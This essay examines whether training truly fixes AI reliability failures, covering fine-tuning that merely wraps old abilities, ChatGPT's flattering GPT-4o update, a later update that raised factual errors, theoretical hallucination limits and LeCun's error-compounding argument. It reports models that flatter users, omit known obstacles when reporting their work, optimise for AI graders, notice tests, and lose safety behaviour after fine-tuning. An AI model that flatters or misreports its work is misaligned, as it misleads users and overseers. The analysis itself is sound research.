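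For most users, such losses matter little. They could never rely on a model to solve a problem it got right once in a hundred attempts, and the same training made the model much more dependable on many other problems. The losses matter more to people who can generate hundreds of attempts and check them automatically, and to developers who hoped to strengthen the rare successes later. These counts record only whether a model ever solved a problem, so they don't show how often a worse change occurred, such as a model going from being right on 40% of attempts to being right on 1%.

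Consistent errors are also harder to notice. A model trained to answer consistently could make fewer mistakes overall, but more of the remaining ones could get past a majority vote or the double-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested.

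## The view that training hides or moves failures

Sceptics accept that training can improve test results, but they doubt that a better result means the failure has gone. Suppose an assistant that checks expense claims approves almost anything if the employee sounds confident. Its developer trains it on a few thousand examples, and it then passes every test. Training may only have suppressed the tendency, which could come back when the developer next trains the model for another purpose. Or training may have confined the failure to untested settings, so that the assistant rejects bad claims in a chat but still approves them in a spreadsheet. Or it may have replaced the failure with another, so that the assistant now rejects valid claims too. A developer who tests only bad claims, and only in a chat, would see a perfect score in all three cases.

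### Looking inside a fine-tuned model

Outputs alone don't show whether a tendency is gone or merely inactive, so some researchers examine the calculations inside the model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, combined four ways of finding out what fine-tuning does to these calculations, because each can mislead on its own:

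- Probing trains a very simple classifier to read a piece of information, such as a count, from the numbers at one layer. If the classifier succeeds, the model is still calculating that information, even if it never appears in an answer.
- Pruning deletes a few of the model's neurons (small units of calculation) or the connections between them, to see which behaviour changes.
- Attention maps show which parts of the input the model draws on.
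- Reverse fine-tuning trains the model on its original kind of data again. If the old behaviour returns much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, fine-tuning probably left most of it in place.

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model learned in pretraining, so Jain and colleagues built small models whose abilities they controlled. In their main experiment, they trained a model to count particular letters in strings of text, then fine-tuned it to count the letter "b". In some versions, they made every string in the fine-tuning data contain exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting the "a"s, which it already did well, and adding one.

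Models that had rarely counted b before took this shortcut. They did well on new strings only if these also had one more b than a. A probe could still read the old count of a from inside the models. When the researchers had fine-tuned gently, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the new ability to count b. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an old ability a "wrapper".

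Reverse fine-tuning gave a more mixed result. Models that had practised counting b during pretraining went back to counting a within 100 to 1,000 training steps. Models that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count only b needed about 4,500, and succeeded only when training made larger changes at each step. The earlier ability to count a therefore gave the shortcut models a fairly modest head start.

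Fine-tuning did sometimes change the old mechanism. In another version of the experiment, the researchers wrote a counting program directly into a model's parameters. After gentle fine-tuning to count b's, the model still attended to the a's. The attention pattern changed only when the researchers removed the coincidence between the two letters from the data and used a higher learning rate, which makes the changes at each step larger. How deeply fine-tuning repairs a model therefore depends on how developers do it.

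### Stories without twists

In a more realistic experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small models to write children's stories with features such as a twist, foreshadowing or a bad ending. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. To do this, they filtered twists out of the training data, either alone or with one of two other procedures. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist during this last stage, for the higher of two learning rates.

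| How the model lost its twists | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second and fourth models both put a twist in 12% of their stories at the start, so they would have scored the same on a test of their outputs. But only one of them had previously learned to write twists, and after 30 steps of retraining it put them in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the other. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the first column alone.

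Filtering alone didn't even suppress the behaviour properly, since 44% of stories still had a twist.

The percentages are rough. A language model judged whether each story had a twist, and nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56% and 31% is nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. The other measurements are more convincing. Probes could still detect the forbidden feature inside the fine-tuned models, and within 30 to 300 steps of retraining, these models reached a level of prediction error that the comparison models never reached.

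*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) took a similar approach to toxic language. It examined direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It concluded that training had bypassed the mechanism that produced toxic language without removing it.

Both studies are old by the standards of this field, and their models were far smaller than today's. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, a newer paper, found that reinforcement learning leaves a model's internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This result is consistent with the older studies and suggests that the pattern isn't limited to fine-tuning on examples, although it concerns only one kind of error.

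### When a trace of the old behaviour matters

Finding an old ability inside a model is weaker evidence of a hidden failure than it may seem. A model that no longer flatters its users should still be able to write a flattering courtier in a play, so it has to retain some representation of flattery. The retained ability matters for reliability only if something in ordinary use or later training can bring the behaviour back.

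Jain and colleagues worry most that a company could accidentally strip away a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it for an unrelated task. A repair to a reliability failure could be lost in the same way. For example, a company might buy a model that has learned not to invent case law, fine-tune it on its own confidently written legal memos, and find that the invented cases return. The experiments make this plausible, but the researchers tested it most directly by retraining models on the behaviour that fine-tuning had suppressed. Unrelated training might revive that behaviour more slowly or not at all.

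The idea of a hidden mechanism also fits systematic failures better than random ones. If a model always agrees with a confident user, a specific mechanism may produce the agreement. But when a model miscounts mugs one time in ten, the wrong answers may come from the same process as the right ones. Training that reduces the error rate to one in a thousand may then have made wrong answers less likely without leaving a separate, hidden fault to remove.

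Another objection is that the researchers planted the behaviours they later found, in one case by writing a program into the model by hand. A planted ability may be unusually tidy. Natural tendencies come from huge amounts of varied text, and many parts of the model may contribute to them, so deleting 15 neurons might have little effect on such a tendency. Jain and colleagues say they don't expect real abilities to fit their definition as neatly as the artificial ones do. A tendency with many overlapping causes could be harder to revive with a small change, but also harder to remove in the first place.

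### Repairs that work only on the tested cases

The letter-counting experiment also shows how a repair can work only on cases like those in training, even if the developers do nothing obviously wrong. The shortcut models had learned to give right answers, even on new strings, as long as the strings still had one more b than a. They would have scored high enough on a held-out test with the same coincidence to reach level 3 of the five levels of success. But they failed once the coincidence was gone, so they would not have reached level 4.

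Jain and colleagues give an example closer to ordinary language, in which a model has to continue a film review that begins "The movie was definitely not bad". A model that relies on negative words will complain about the film, while one that recognises the writer's opinion will praise it. The two models might do equally well on most reviews, because people who dislike a film tend to use negative words.

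How much a shortcut matters depends on how often it works in use. In the invented example below, one model has learned a shortcut that is right 99% of the time where it applies and never right elsewhere. The other has learned the task properly and is right 95% of the time on every kind of case.

| Share of cases where the shortcut applies | Shortcut model | Model that learned the task |
|---|---|---|
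| 100% (the test) | 99% | 95% |
| 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |

A developer who chose between these models by their test scores would pick the one that uses the shortcut. That would be the better model only if the shortcut applied to more than 96% of real cases.

In the experiment, models with enough earlier practice at counting b avoided the shortcut even when most of the fine-tuning strings contained the coincidence, as long as some did not. Models with almost no earlier practice could also learn to count b properly, but only with both a higher learning rate and some strings without the coincidence. For the expense assistant, this suggests training on confident employees with valid claims, hesitant ones with invalid claims, and both valid and invalid claims in spreadsheets as well as chats. The researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had put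 it there, but a developer can vary the data this way only for shortcuts they have thought of.

### How training made ChatGPT more flattering

Training can also cause failures. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was overly flattering. Infobae (2026) reports that users shared screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote, and that one person on Reddit said it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, and that the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere answers.

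A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and training scores answers as

reward = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight that the developer gives to user approval. An honest answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) With w at 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.90 and the flattering one 0.78, so training favours honesty. With w at 1, the scores are 1.30 and 1.50, and training favours flattery. The preference switches at w = 0.5, though nobody has changed what counts as a good answer.

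People seem to approve of flattery. The Tom's Guide article *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in Science, of how 11 models responded to personal dilemmas. The models sided with the user 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

The GPT-4o episode supports the sceptics' claim that training moves failures around, but it also shows that developers can reverse some of these shifts. OpenAI knew which signal it had overweighted, and it could restore the earlier model. OpenAI would have found it much harder to deal with a side effect that users enjoyed and nobody complained about.

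### Shorter answers and more factual errors

Eighteen months later, OpenAI tried to reduce flattery again, and this time other measures got worse. GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, began to reach users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan on 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On 29 October OpenAI updated it to give more concise answers with less excessively flattering language, Tom's Guide reports. Plus and Pro subscribers get the updated model only when they run out of messages with the main one.

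OpenAI also published an addendum to the model's safety report. According to Infobae, the 29 October version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart, but gives figures for answer length and for its tests on health questions.

| | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
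| Average length of answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Every score fell. The largest drop was on the difficult health questions, where the updated model lost about a sixth of its earlier score. Some of the differences may be partly due to chance. The updated model's MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the older score is equally uncertain and the two are independent, the fall of about three points is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Chance is also unlikely to explain why all six factual measures got worse. If the measures were independent and nothing had really changed, all six would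 get worse only once in 64 times. However, OpenAI's measures probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real decline than this figure suggests.

The evidence that reducing flattery caused the factual errors in OpenAI's update is incomplete. The update changed both the length and the tone of the answers, and either change, or something else in the training, could have caused the errors. Shortening answers could also raise some error rates without adding any false statements. If an answer makes ten claims and one is wrong, its error rate is 10%. If the model leaves out two of the correct claims, the rate rises to 12.5%. The share of answers containing an error would stay the same.

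The update's benefit is also less well documented than its drawbacks. The published results show that it made some things worse, but Infobae, citing the AI news site Mixed, reports that OpenAI's announcement included neither example conversations nor comparative results for the reduction in flattery.

Free users still saw fewer factual errors than in August. In Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol, the larger model, made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged errors. GPT-6 Luna, at higher reasoning settings, matched the older and larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The October update seems to have reversed part of a real improvement. A sceptic could fairly cite it as an example of exchanging one failure for another within a few weeks, but the change over a few months was still progress.

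### A stronger model that leaves out problems

The GPT-6.2 models, which followed in November 2026, may be another case of exchange. According to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of unwanted behaviour but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For instance, an agent might say it has finished a program without mentioning that one part never ran. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to manipulate into answering forbidden requests. It adjusted them before release, but thezvi says this only partly solved the problem.

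Omitting an obstacle can be worse for a user than failing openly, because it gives the user no reason to check the work. Omitting obstacles also shows why one score for good behaviour isn't enough. In a post about reactions to the release, thezvi relays a result from the research firm SemiAnalysis: GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a professional-work benchmark, about four times the previous best of 9.3%. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. The model therefore improved a lot at asking permission but got worse at admitting problems, and an average of the two could have risen or fallen.

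Users' reports are also mixed. Several people who work on difficult mathematics said Astra had made progress where other models had been stuck. The media and software company Every, which tried the model before release, called it a step back for writing and found it stopped too early on long programming jobs. The commentator thezvi thinks the model is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will reward, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, this would be the same kind of error OpenAI made with the thumbs-up button, except that the approval came from an AI grader instead of users. But this interpretation is based on scattered reports, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

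These side effects don't always go in the same direction. In September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna had done better than their predecessors on OpenAI's tests of misleading claims about coding work. A developer can evidently make this failure rarer in one model and then see a closely related one become more common in the next.

### When a suppressed failure is good enough

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that a failure that never appears in real use does no harm, so it makes little difference to users whether training removed its cause or only suppressed it. People already judge most technology by how it performs in use. It would be odd to reject a translation system that translates every contract correctly just because a probe can find traces of an old mistranslation inside the model.

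This reply is persuasive if the model's use is narrow and stable. For example, a company might use one version of a model to sort invoices in three standard formats. It can test the model on thousands of its own invoices, so shortcuts that work on the tests will also work on the job. Nobody fine-tunes the model, so nothing revives its old failures. The invoices come from regular suppliers who have no reason to trick it. If it puts an invoice in the wrong folder, someone will notice at the end of the month and move it. This company would waste money by finding out whether an old failure is gone or merely inactive.

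Most of this changes for a general chatbot. Users make requests that no test included, and some users deliberately look for wordings that bring back suppressed behaviour. Developers also retrain the model often. The first version of GPT-6 Luna served free users for only three weeks, so evidence that a failure was rare in that version had to be collected again for the next. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

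How much a rare failure matters also depends on how widely the system is used. If a suppressed failure still occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, a firm with 1,000 conversations a month would see it about once in eight years. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and even if each had only one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 5,000 times a week. That would be a minor annoyance if the failure were an unnecessary compliment, but a serious problem if the chatbot were encouraging people to stop taking their medicine.

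Even where suppression is good enough, developers have to check for exchange. The invoice company might train its model to stop misfiling invoices and not notice that it now sends twice as many to a person for review. The company would have to count those reviews too, and decide whether the extra work costs more than the mistakes did.

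## The view that some errors cannot be trained away

Sceptics who say that training hides failures rely mostly on experiments, whose results a better training method could overturn. Some critics go further and argue mathematically that certain errors will survive any training. Their best-known arguments concern facts too rare to learn, the limits of what any computer program can get right, and the way language models write one token at a time. The mathematics is sound in each case, so the dispute is about whether the assumptions fit real models.

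### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) imagine ideal training data, with no falsehoods and at most one fact per document. They ask how often a pretrained model would still state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

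The answer depends on the "missing mass", the share of future statements that will concern something absent from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this share from the proportion of the data that appears exactly once. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is in much the same position as the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday isn't in the set.

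Pretraining teaches a model to imitate this mixture. If a model matches the text well, about 20% of the birthdays it states will be ones it has never seen. It cannot know these dates, and a random guess is right 1 time in 365, so about 19.9% of all its birthday statements will be false.

The model may have memorised all 200 of the birthdays that appear once. The birthdays it gets wrong are ones missing from the training data, and the 200 only indicate how many of those there are.

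In general, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods increasingly outnumber truths. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple program that repeats memorised facts and invents new ones at the estimated rate. It comes very close to this minimum, so nobody could prove a much higher one from the same assumptions.

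Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it produces statements as often as they occur in the text. For example, the statements it produces with a probability of one in a million should, on average, each make up one in a million of the statements in the text. Calibration in this sense does not refer to the confidence a model states.

The estimate also assumes that the training statements are independent draws from one source. If developers duplicated every training document, no fact would appear only once, but the model would not have learned any new birthdays.

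The argument covers only arbitrary facts. A model can learn the rule that decides whether 17 is less than 252,395, so there is no statistical reason for it to get this wrong. Titles of books and articles are arbitrary, but most appear in many places, so the training data omits few of them. Kalai and Vempala concluded that invented references must have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity, and that developers might be able to remove them. Queen and Zou's finding that the newest models rarely invent citations fits this prediction.

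### Judging statements and producing them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They also connected it to a simpler task, judging whether a statement is valid. Their imagined test is half valid statements from the training text and half randomly chosen errors. The language model serves as the judge: a statement passes if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

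generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from adding the rates of the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 10% of the valid statements, it misjudges 10% of the test, but the two rates add up to 20%.

1. The model produces each accepted error with a probability above 1/E. The accepted errors are a tenth of all E errors, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model produces.
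2. The valid statements that the judge accepts make up 90% of the text. A calibrated model therefore produces accepted statements 90% of the time and rejected ones 10% of the time.
3. Nearly all of that 10% consists of errors, because there are too few valid statements for the rejected ones to account for much of it.
4. Errors therefore make up about 20% of what the model produces, which is twice the judging error rate.

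Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change.

For birthdays, the result again gives a minimum close to the share that appear once, but the corrections can be large. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the formula gives a minimum, before subtracting δ, of about 18% for a hundred million training examples but only about 8% for a million.

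The comparison with judging also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two, and must complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". In both cases its only input is "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it will be wrong at least half the time on average. More training would not help, but a model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem.

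More recently, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Some kinds of model may therefore avoid an error that is unavoidable for another.

### What abstention changes

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their minimum hallucination rate applies to a model that states facts as often as its training text does. Developers can instead train a model to abstain when it doesn't know, for example by penalizing wrong answers as Kalai and colleagues propose.

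The option to abstain is not enough by itself, because the 2025 result already allows for it. If the training text rarely contains "I don't know", a calibrated model will rarely produce it. To avoid errors, the model has to abstain more often than the text would predict, which makes it miscalibrated in the sense that Kalai and Vempala use. It can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, since "I don't know" accurately reflects its uncertainty about an unfamiliar birthday. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would imitate human text very poorly.

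*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that deliberately miscalibrating models to favour well-learned facts reduced hallucination. The exact relationship between rare facts, miscalibration and false statements varied a lot between models and datasets, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

Abstaining doesn't give a model the facts it lacks. If 20% of the birthdays people ask about are missing from the training data, a model with a perfect memory can at best answer 80% of the questions correctly and decline the rest, apart from lucky guesses. If it identifies only nine out of ten of the missing names as unfamiliar, it will still give a false date for about 2% of all questions. Developers could fine-tune it on the missing birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations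 and later increased them. The argument therefore puts a firm limit on how many questions a model can answer correctly from its training data, but not on how rarely it states falsehoods.

### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more general conclusion that does not depend on calibration or rare facts. They treat a language model as a program that always finishes and returns an answer, and the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct answer to every question. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong.

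Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It works as follows:

1. Number all the models of some kind, such as all those that run within a certain time limit. Count each stage of a model's training as a separate model.
2. Number all possible questions.
3. Make a table of every model's answer to every question.
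4. Define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, and so on.

In this small example, the answers are numbers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Truth, simple version | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Truth, stronger version | 5 | 8 | 10 |

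The simple version sets the correct answers by adding 1 to the numbers on the diagonal (4, 2 and 3), so every model gets at least one question wrong. In the stronger version, the correct answer to question n is larger than any answer that models 1 through n give to it. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong from question 2 onward, and so on, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

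Asking a model to check its own work does not help, because the model and its check together form another program, which has its own row in the table.

The proof's obvious weakness is that Xu and colleagues choose the truth to contradict the models. Nothing connects this truth to medicine, law or anything else people ask about. They also name some real problems that are too hard for language models, such as listing every string of a given length that uses only two letters. For length 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, far more than any chatbot could write out. But a model can say that the list is too long. Under the formal definition, this would be a hallucination because it isn't the one correct answer, although Xu and colleagues accept elsewhere that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

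They also say that their theorem does not apply to models that use databases or other outside tools, because it concerns models that learn the truth only from examples. This exception seems too broad, because a model with a calculator is still a program, and the same construction can produce a ground truth that its answers contradict.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Some writers treat the theorem as evidence that errors are common, which it is not. A model that failed on every question longer than a billion characters, and on no others, would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would ever ask one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is therefore wrong to infer from the infinite number of failing inputs that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

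Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this objection into a theorem. They accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it, then show that the probability of a model being asked a question it gets wrong can still be made as low as anyone likes. For example, suppose half of all the questions people ask are question 0, a quarter are question 1, an eighth are question 2, and so on. If a model gets question 20 and every later question wrong, it fails on infinitely many questions but gives a wrong answer only about once in every million times it is asked.

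The program in their proof memorises its training examples. They choose a length limit that very few questions exceed, then collect enough examples to include nearly every shorter question people are likely to ask. The program looks up the answer if the question is among its examples and otherwise returns a blank. With a higher length limit and more data, the error rate falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the training answers are correct and that the questions in use come from the same source as those in training.

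Nobody could build this program for ordinary language, because 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10^28 strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs enormous amounts of data and show that this is unavoidable without assumptions about the structure of language. Real models depend on that structure. For example, a model that has learned to add does not need to have seen every sum. The theorem therefore shows that the diagonal argument does not make frequent errors inevitable, but it does not establish how rare errors will be after any realistic training.

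How much these failures matter also depends on who chooses the questions. Suzuki and colleagues compare their result with data compression, where engineers accept a method that fails on a huge number of possible messages if those messages are very unlikely as a group. This is reasonable when the messages come from ordinary users, but much less reassuring when an attacker can search for a failing message and send it repeatedly.

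### Errors that multiply with length

Language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce each token from the ones before it, including the ones they have just written. In a talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this dooms them. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and let n be the number of tokens. Then

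chance that the whole answer is correct = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.001 and the answer has 1,000 tokens, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance falls quickly as answers get longer:

| Error probability per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

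This is the same curve as in Ord's half-life model, with tokens in place of minutes.

In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun says that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that are not autoregressive. But a smaller e may be all that a user needs. If training cuts e to a tenth of its current value, the model can write answers ten times as long with the same reliability, and nothing in the formula prevents e from falling further.

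Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time is not a statistical cause of error. Any method of producing whole documents, even one that never makes a mistake, can be described as choosing one token at a time. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. Kalai and Vempala do allow that a model with limited computing power might begin a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, that the model cannot recover from them, and that any wrong token ruins the answer. LeCun acknowledges the first assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his slides as "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that he called it a strong assumption in an interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding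 Argument*, considers the algebra correct and thinks experiments should settle whether the assumptions hold.

If errors cluster, more answers are correct than the formula predicts. In 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, an average error rate of 0.001 per token produces about 1,000 wrong tokens. If the errors are independent, about 63% of the answers contain at least one. If they always come in groups of ten within the same answer, at most about 10% do.

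Dependence can also make matters worse, because a model that has made a mistake may go on to build on it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a rough formula in which each expected error adds to the failure rate of later steps:

failure rate at step t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the failure rate of a step when everything before it is correct, and c is the effect of earlier errors. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the fiftieth step would fail about 2.6% of the time. The paper does not estimate c from data, so these values are only an illustration.

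### When a model can repair its mistakes

The assumption that errors are permanent makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model again has a 0.001 chance of going wrong at each token, but once wrong, it has a chance r of getting back on track at each later token. As the output gets longer, the probability that the model is on track approaches r/(r + 0.001) instead of zero.

| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
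|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 98% |

Even if the model takes 100 tokens on average to notice a mistake, its reliability levels off at 91%. Training can therefore improve long answers by raising the rate at which the model notices mistakes (r) as well as by lowering the rate at which it makes them (e).

Models do recover from errors in practice. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning, then revise it and end with the right one. This would help explain why GPT-5.6 Terra made fewer errors when it reasoned for longer, although LeCun's formula predicts more errors in a longer text if e stays the same. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can strengthen this ability in agents.

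*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still regards early errors as the main structural weakness of autoregressive models, because a model cannot go back and undo what it has written, and proposes a form of reinforcement learning as a remedy. How serious the weakness is depends on how people use the text. A corrected slip in the working of a sum is harmless if they read only the final answer, but if an agent has already emailed the wrong customer, a later correction can only limit the damage.

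Many wrong tokens don't matter. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) allows for this by accepting any output within a set distance of the reference answer. For a computer program, that distance could be the number of tests it fails. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates tokens by how much distant parts of the text depend on them. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens in an answer can spoil it, an error rate of 0.001 per token leaves the answer correct 95% of the time.

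LeCun's formula is more realistic for long factual reports than for calculations. A false claim about a company's revenue, for example, will usually go uncorrected because nothing later in the report depends on it. If a report makes 100 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, there is a 37% chance that all of them are true. Reports that people write one claim at a time have the same problem.

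### "Never zero" and "never low enough"

Calling errors "inevitable" can mean that the error rate will never be zero, or that it will never be low enough for a particular use. The second claim requires a minimum error rate that is too high for that use. *Innovation* (2026) makes a similar distinction within Kalai and Vempala's result, between the existence of hallucinations and their rate.

| Argument | Minimum error rate | Training that it leaves untouched |
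|---|---|---|
| Facts that appear once | Yes, for models calibrated to their training text | Rewards for abstention and honest confidence, and all training on tasks that follow rules |
| Diagonalisation | None | Any training that makes errors rarer on the questions people ask |
| Multiplying errors | Only if errors are independent and permanent and e cannot fall further | Training that lowers e or teaches a model to repair mistakes |

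None of the three arguments counts against training for consistency. A model that already solves a problem nine times out of ten has the knowledge and computing power it needs, so neither a missing fact nor an uncomputable function explains why it fails the tenth time. LeCun's formula might explain the failure, but it also implies that lowering e, the probability of an error at each token, would make such failures rarer.

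The diagonal argument is strongest at level 5 of the five levels of success, which requires a guarantee. It rules out any guarantee that a general problem solver will answer every possible question correctly, whatever the reward or training data. It leaves open a guarantee for a narrow task, such as reading dates from a fixed set of forms, because the correct answers there are not defined to contradict the model's.

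More recent theoretical work examines how often errors must happen. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an idealised program that learns a language from examples and then produces new sentences in it. The program may keep making errors indefinitely, but only at a limited rate. The paper proves that some collections of languages are impossible to learn in this way without errors, and that a higher permitted rate makes more of them possible. For these collections, some error rates are too low for any program to achieve. The languages are abstract sets of strings, however, and proving a similar minimum for drafting contracts or answering medical questions would require further assumptions about those tasks.

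## The view that the system around the model must do the work

If some errors will survive any training, an alternative is to build a dependable system out of an undependable model. Engineers already do this with other parts. For example, error-correcting codes repair bits that flip in computer memory and communication signals. People who hold this view think reliability should come less from the model's parameters than from what surrounds them: the time the model gets to reason, the sources and tools it can use, the checks on its answers, and the way the work is divided. Most of these changes need no retraining, so a company can apply them to a model it bought and undo them if they don't work.

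### Time to reason

The simplest aid is to give a model time to write out its working before it answers. The model can then build on what it has already written, which turns one hard problem into a series of easier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps on a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then had to add up the numbers for some of those words.

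When models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With time to reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy. These models are all more than a year old, so their ranking no longer matters much, but reasoning made a very large difference.

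Reasoning helps less if the model starts from bad information, which may be why Kelly and colleagues saw much smaller gains on images than on text. A model that misidentifies which mugs are steaming will probably get the wrong total, however carefully it counts. Reasoning also does little to make up for missing facts. The Decoder reports that on the Halluhard benchmark, DeepSeek's reasoning model made things up as much as its ordinary chat model did.

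### Looking things up

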